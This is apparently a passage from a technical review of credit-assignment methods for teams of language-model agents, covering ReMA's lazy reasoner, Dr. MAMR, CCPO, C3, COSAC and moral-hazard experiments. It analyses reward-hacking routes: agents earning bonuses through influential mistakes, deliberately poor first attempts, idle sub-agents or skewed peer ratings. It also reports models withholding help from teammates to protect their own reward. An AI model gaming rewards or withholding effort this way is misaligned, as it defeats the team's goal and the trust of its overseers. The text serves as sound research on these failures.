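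An agent's idleness is optimal only if no better joint policy gives it something to do. If the agent could raise G by acting while the others' behaviour stayed the same, its idleness is a fault, and a clearer reward may correct it. If it couldn't, its idleness may still be suboptimal. The agent may be like the untrained footballer, who would help the team after enough practice, or like one of two agents facing a heavy machine, who would help if the other joined in.

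Bhustali and colleagues could check this directly. When a single working component is enough, the central plan maintains components 1 and 2 and lets components 3 and 4 fail, because they cost more to repair (80 and 90, compared with 50 and 30). Agents 3 and 4 are therefore right to do nothing. In the worst run of one central learning method, agent 1 also did nothing, and only component 2 was maintained. That policy cost about 6% more than the method's best run, which maintained both components 1 and 2. Agent 1's inaction looks the same as that of agents 3 and 4, and only comparison with a better policy shows that it is a fault. Such a comparison is rarely available for larger systems. Even with four components, the planning program ran for 48 hours without fully closing the gap between its upper and lower bounds on the optimal cost.

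## Lazy agents in teams of language models

In a team of language models, laziness is sometimes visible in the transcript, for example when an agent assigned the calculations replies with a blank. In such a team, several models (or one model with several sets of instructions) take roles such as planner and solver, and write messages in turn about the same problem. An agent's action is a whole message. A program checks the final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

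Many of these teams learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The team attempts the same question several times. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every message in that attempt. If two of four attempts succeed, every message in those two, even a blank one, has an advantage of +1, and every message in the other two has −1. This advantage is the team reward with a baseline. It is factored, but it doesn't distinguish between the roles.

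### A reasoner that stopped reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-agent system called ReMA, in which a planner breaks a mathematics problem into steps and a reasoner carries them out. In one example, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed only the repeated L and did the whole calculation itself, getting 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner gave a blank reply, the planner declared the work finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer. But E also occurs twice, so the right answer is 7!/(2! · 2!) = 1,260.

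In other cases the reasoner summarised or copied what the planner had written. Zhang and colleagues found this surprising in a team whose agents take turns, because a useless early message leaves later agents with less to work with, which should discourage such messages.

They measured how much each message mattered in three steps:

1. Take one message from a finished conversation.
2. Have the model process the next message again, but suppress all its attention to the chosen one, so that it cannot draw on those words.
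3. Compare the model's output probabilities with and without the suppression. A small difference means that the message had little influence.

The table shows the scores of four versions of the system on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. All four use a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Version | Score (%) | Influence of the reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 | Substantial |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 | Far below the planner's |
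| Trained with ReMA, with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6 | Closer to the planner's, but lower than before training |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4 | Grew during training |

The paper's main results give 78.6 for the last version. The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three problems, so the influence measurements are better evidence of laziness than the scores. During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

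Training raised the average score across seven sets of problems from 50.2 to 52.0. But a single model trained on its own reached 55.1, so the team would have done better without the division of labour.

### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to ReMA's training objective, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, T, to stop long conversations from dominating. The table shows the effect on a group of four attempts, two with a blank reply and two with a worked one. The last column is the advantage divided by T.

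| Attempt | Turns | Advantage | Push on each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply, right answer | 2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Worked reply, right answer | 5 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Blank reply, wrong answer | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Worked reply, wrong answer | 5 | −1 | −0.2 |

Among the right answers, the blank reply gets 2.5 times as much reinforcement as the worked one. The theorem behind the explanation generalises this to any two attempts that start alike and end with the same reward. The shorter one has the larger effect on the model, unless the longer one's undivided contribution is larger by a factor of at least the ratio of their lengths. Zhang and colleagues also found that lazy conversations had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps.

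The theorem doesn't fully explain the laziness. Zhang and colleagues write that a short attempt with a wrong answer is penalised less than a long one, but their formula penalises the short attempt more (see the last two rows). In this group, the two pushes on blank replies cancel, as do the two on worked replies. More generally, if the type of reply fixes the number of turns, dividing by T changes how fast the agent learns but not, on average, which reply it comes to prefer.

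Subtracting the group's average prevents the bias here. If the raw reward were simply divided by T, a blank reply that succeeds half the time would get 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 per turn, while a worked reply that succeeds 90% of the time would get only 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18. Such a reward isn't factored, because an agent can raise it just by ending the conversation sooner.

Even with the subtraction, a bias remains if the number of turns depends on the outcome. Suppose worked replies take five turns when they succeed but only two when they fail. Their pushes are then +0.2 and −0.5, which average −0.15, while blank replies still average 0. The agent would learn to leave blanks even though both kinds of reply succeed equally often. The published turn counts are split by whether a conversation was lazy, not by whether it succeeded, so they don't show whether this happened.

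### Paying for influence

The method that reached 78.4, called Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. The first is to stop dividing by T.

The second is a bonus for influence. The program removes a message from the conversation and checks how much the probability of the next message changes. A single case may depend on the exact wording, so it averages the result over all messages in the batch that express nearly the same idea. Zhang and colleagues call this Shapley-inspired, though it averages over similar messages and not over coalitions of agents. (As printed, their formula has the opposite sign and would favour messages that make the next one less likely. This is presumably a slip.)

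The third change lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward when hiding the earlier work makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The untrained model hardly ever restarted, so it first learned from examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

Zhang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter system without each of these changes. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

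| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Still dividing by turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence bonus | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

All three changes seem to help, and the influence bonus seems to help most. The AIME24 results are weak evidence because the differences amount to only one or two of the test's 30 problems. Averaged over seven tests, the complete method scored 58.4, ahead of the single model's 55.1. It also led with models of 3 and 14 billion parameters. ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 training steps, while Dr. MAMR's training remained stable.

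Like the extra rewards in LEICA and LAIES, the influence bonus isn't factored, because an agent can earn it with an influential mistake. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this. In the ELLIPSE example, the planner's mistaken formula determined everything that followed, so the formula would have scored well for influence.

The bonus is small enough that the outcome matters more. In a group where half the attempts succeed, a right answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one, while one standard deviation of extra influence is worth 0.1. An agent therefore gains from a message with that much extra influence if it lowers the team's chance of success by less than 5 percentage points. But the bonus is easy to learn from, because it depends only on the message and the one after it, not on everything that happens later.

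The restart reward takes the outcome into account, but an agent might still earn it by writing a poor first attempt and discarding it. Bonuses for other kinds of activity carry similar risks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a training reward for Kimi models that combines the team's performance with terms for parallel work and for finishing. A coordinating agent could earn the parallel term by starting sub-agents that contribute nothing.

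### Comparing the answer with and without a message

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* pays an agent for changing the result. Its method, CCPO, trains a thinker that writes out some reasoning and a solver that reads it and gives the final answer. For each question, the team makes four joint attempts, and the solver also answers four times without seeing any reasoning. The thinker's credit for an attempt is

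R_joint − R_solo.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the thinker gets +1 if the team was right and the solver alone was wrong, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if both did equally well. This is the wonderful life utility with the thinker's message clamped to "empty". The solver answers again without the message, so the calculation also removes the message's effect on the solver. The solo result doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote, so the thinker's credit is factored. The program later rescales the credit with a strictly increasing function, which keeps it factored.

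Learnability is more doubtful. The proof that CCPO can reduce noise compares it with a shared reward that has no baseline, but GRPO already subtracts the average of each question's attempts. Suppose all four joint attempts succeed, and the solver alone succeeds in two of its four. The credits are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which GRPO turns into advantages of about −1, −1, +1 and +1. GRPO then discourages two of the thinker's messages only because the solo attempts paired with them happened to succeed. Under the shared reward, all four advantages would be 0. The paper doesn't discuss this case, but its formulas imply that the solo results, which are independent of the messages, add noise to the thinker's signal after GRPO subtracts the group average.

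The solver's signal is a mixture of the joint result and the solo result. If the thinker has made no difference on average, the two count equally. The solo part can reward the solver for getting better at working alone, even if the solver gets worse at using the thinker's message, so its signal need not be factored.

With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Across all the problem sets, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. But each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO sometimes did much worse, as when one model's AMC23 score fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. CCPO also uses twelve messages per question instead of eight, and eight answer checks instead of four. Removing the thinker from trained teams lowered MATH500 scores by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the solvers did make some use of its messages.

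The same paper tests SEPO, an alternative that takes less compute, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. Each agent's reward is a verdict of +1 or −1, adjusted by at most 0.2 based on the ratings. An agent can raise its reward by changing the ratings it gives without improving the answer, so this signal isn't factored either, though the verdict always outweighs the ratings.

### Replaying the rest of the conversation

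In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the reset method, which can't be used with physical robots, to teams that work in text. If the record of a conversation contains everything the later agents read, a program can replace any message and let the team continue from there. Their method, C3, uses these replays instead of a learned critic.

In a team of two, the first agent writes two plans for the same question, and the second writes four solutions for each plan. If the first plan leads to three right answers out of four and the second to one, the plans' values are 0.75 and 0.25, and their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The program compares each solution only with the others for the same plan. This takes 10 messages per question, whereas eight separate attempts by the whole team take 16.

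The comparison is factored if the record is complete, because it bases credit on changes in the final reward and keeps the earlier messages fixed. If an agent also relies on something the record can't restore, such as a website that has changed, the comparison is no longer guaranteed to be factored. Chen and colleagues argue that CCPO's comparison with an empty message shifts the credit of all alternatives at one point by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

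With five training runs per method and answers limited to 512 tokens (pieces of words), C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500. MAGRPO, a group method with a shared reward, reached 74.5%, and MAPPO reached 69.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method, the gains were smaller. On average, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 percentage points and MAPPO by 1.2.

Chen and colleagues also measured how reliable the credit is. They replayed each of four alternative first messages four times, split the replays into two halves, and checked whether both halves ranked the messages alike. The rank correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.16 for three, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first message made almost no difference to the final answer, and the noise was about twice as high as in the two-agent chain. Exact replay therefore keeps the signal aligned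 but doesn't make it easy to learn from in a long chain.

### Credit for the effect on later agents

Replays also require the program to evaluate many more answers, which is expensive if each evaluation means running tests or asking another model. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, estimate an agent's effect on later agents without these extra evaluations. They adapt the aristocrat utility to a sequence, in which later agents react to what the agent does. Their version therefore keeps only the earlier moves fixed:

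credit = E[R | earlier moves and agent k's move] − E[R | earlier moves].

COSAC estimates this from a batch of conversations in three steps:

1. It fits a model that predicts the team's reward as a sum of values, one for each agent's action.
2. For each agent, it has the current models continue the conversation several times, from the action the agent took and from alternative actions.
3. It uses the fitted values to predict the reward of each continuation, and compares the averages.

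Suppose a planner chooses plans A and B equally often, and their fitted values are 0.20 and 0.10. A coder then uses either method X, worth 0.50, or method Y, worth 0.10. The coder picks X in 30% of cases after plan A and in 90% after plan B, so its expected value is 0.22 after A and 0.46 after B. Plan B's own value is 0.05 below average, but the coder's expected value after plan B is 0.12 above average, so plan B's credit is +0.07. Counting only the direct effect would have favoured plan A.

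With exact expected rewards, this credit is factored on the average over later agents' responses. Deshmukh and colleagues choose the baseline to remove whatever the earlier moves already explain. But COSAC replaces the real reward with a fitted one, and if the fit is wrong, the credit can favour the wrong action. Value decomposition had the same weakness in the repair game.

In their XOR game, two agents receive +1 if the numbers they choose are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. No sum of separate values for each agent's action can represent this reward. Normalised regret, which measures reward lost during training, was 0.144 with separate values and 0.104 with the shared reward. Regret fell to 0.084 when the model also had values for pairs of actions.

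In tests with simpler artificial tasks, COSAC did better relative to the shared reward as team size grew. With two agents, the shared reward had slightly lower regret than COSAC (0.116 against 0.125). With ten, COSAC had lower regret (0.102 against 0.125). C3 did worse at every size because its replays used up many of the limited reward evaluations.

In small experiments with language models, four agents answered ten science questions in turn, and the program treated all messages that chose the same answer as the same action, whatever their reasoning. When the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the right answer, the average reward during training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with the shared reward. When it depended on individual correctness, COSAC again had the higher average, but the final reward was slightly higher with the shared reward (0.922 against 0.903).

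In a second experiment, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote short programs for ten tasks, with three runs per task. The average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with the shared reward, so COSAC's shortfall from the maximum of 1 was 61% smaller. One task accounted for 81% of this gain, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). In 22 of the 30 pairs of runs, both methods ended with the same reward.

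### When less noise pays off

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) confirms that in teams of language models, too, a baseline that ignores an agent's own output can help only by reducing noise. In the teams it studies, several agents answer the same question and a router selects one answer. Rewarding only the selected agent misaligns the agents' incentives with the team's goal. Suppose two agents are both right and the router selects agent 1 in 80% of cases. Agent 1 then receives an average reward of 0.8, although the team would do equally well without it. It can increase this reward by making its answers more attractive to the router, even if they are no better than agent 2's.

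The benefit of less noise depended on the size of the team. With three agents answering school mathematics questions, two contribution signals did no better than the shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong then tested teams of nine with a router that selected at random, which made all the signals unbiased. For one role, the contribution signal had 9% of the shared reward's noise, compared with 41% in teams of three. Agents that learned from the contribution signal beat those with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of the three main learning rates, 4 of 10 agents with the shared reward collapsed, but none with the contribution signal did.

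These nine agents didn't read each other's messages, so the test doesn't show that the signal would prevent laziness in a conversation. Estimating contributions can also add noise. With a trained router that selected some agents much more often than others, one estimator was 15 times as noisy as the shared reward, because it divided by the small probabilities of selecting the other agents.

Other methods combine a contribution signal with the shared reward. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) adds Shapley-based credit and a reward for efficient tool use. Ben-Gal and Tong report that Shapley credit preserves the team's average gradient if the calculation replaces missing agents with their average behaviour, but not necessarily if it deletes them. A simpler source of noise is using one baseline for roles with different rewards, which *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists as a cause of unstable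 training. If one role's rewards average 0.8 and another's 0.2, a baseline of 0.5 makes most of the first role's messages look good and most of the second's look bad.

### Agents that keep part of the reward

An agent may also stop helping because helping lowers its private utility. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this in a game where each agent makes a choice with a hidden danger that only another agent can look up. Looking it up reduces the helping agent's reward by 0.10 and makes it give up another 0.35 from its own task. With a scripted partner, looking up the danger guarantees a team prize worth 1.0 in total. If the helping agent receives 40% of the prize, its private utility isn't factored, because it loses 0.05 by helping while the two agents together gain 0.55.

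Malenfant varied the cost of helping and the agent's share without training the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra never helped when helping would have reduced their reward by 0.05, and helped in at least 99% of cases when it would have increased their reward by 0.05. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping reduced its reward, even though it had correctly identified which choice gave it the higher reward. The same misaligned reward can therefore stop one model from helping and leave another's behaviour almost unchanged.

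In another experiment, an automatic method rewrote the models' instructions to raise the average score of both agents. The success rate of teams using Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of cases in which the agents looked up the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. They had learned that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one, so they no longer needed each other's help. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, the rate fell to zero.
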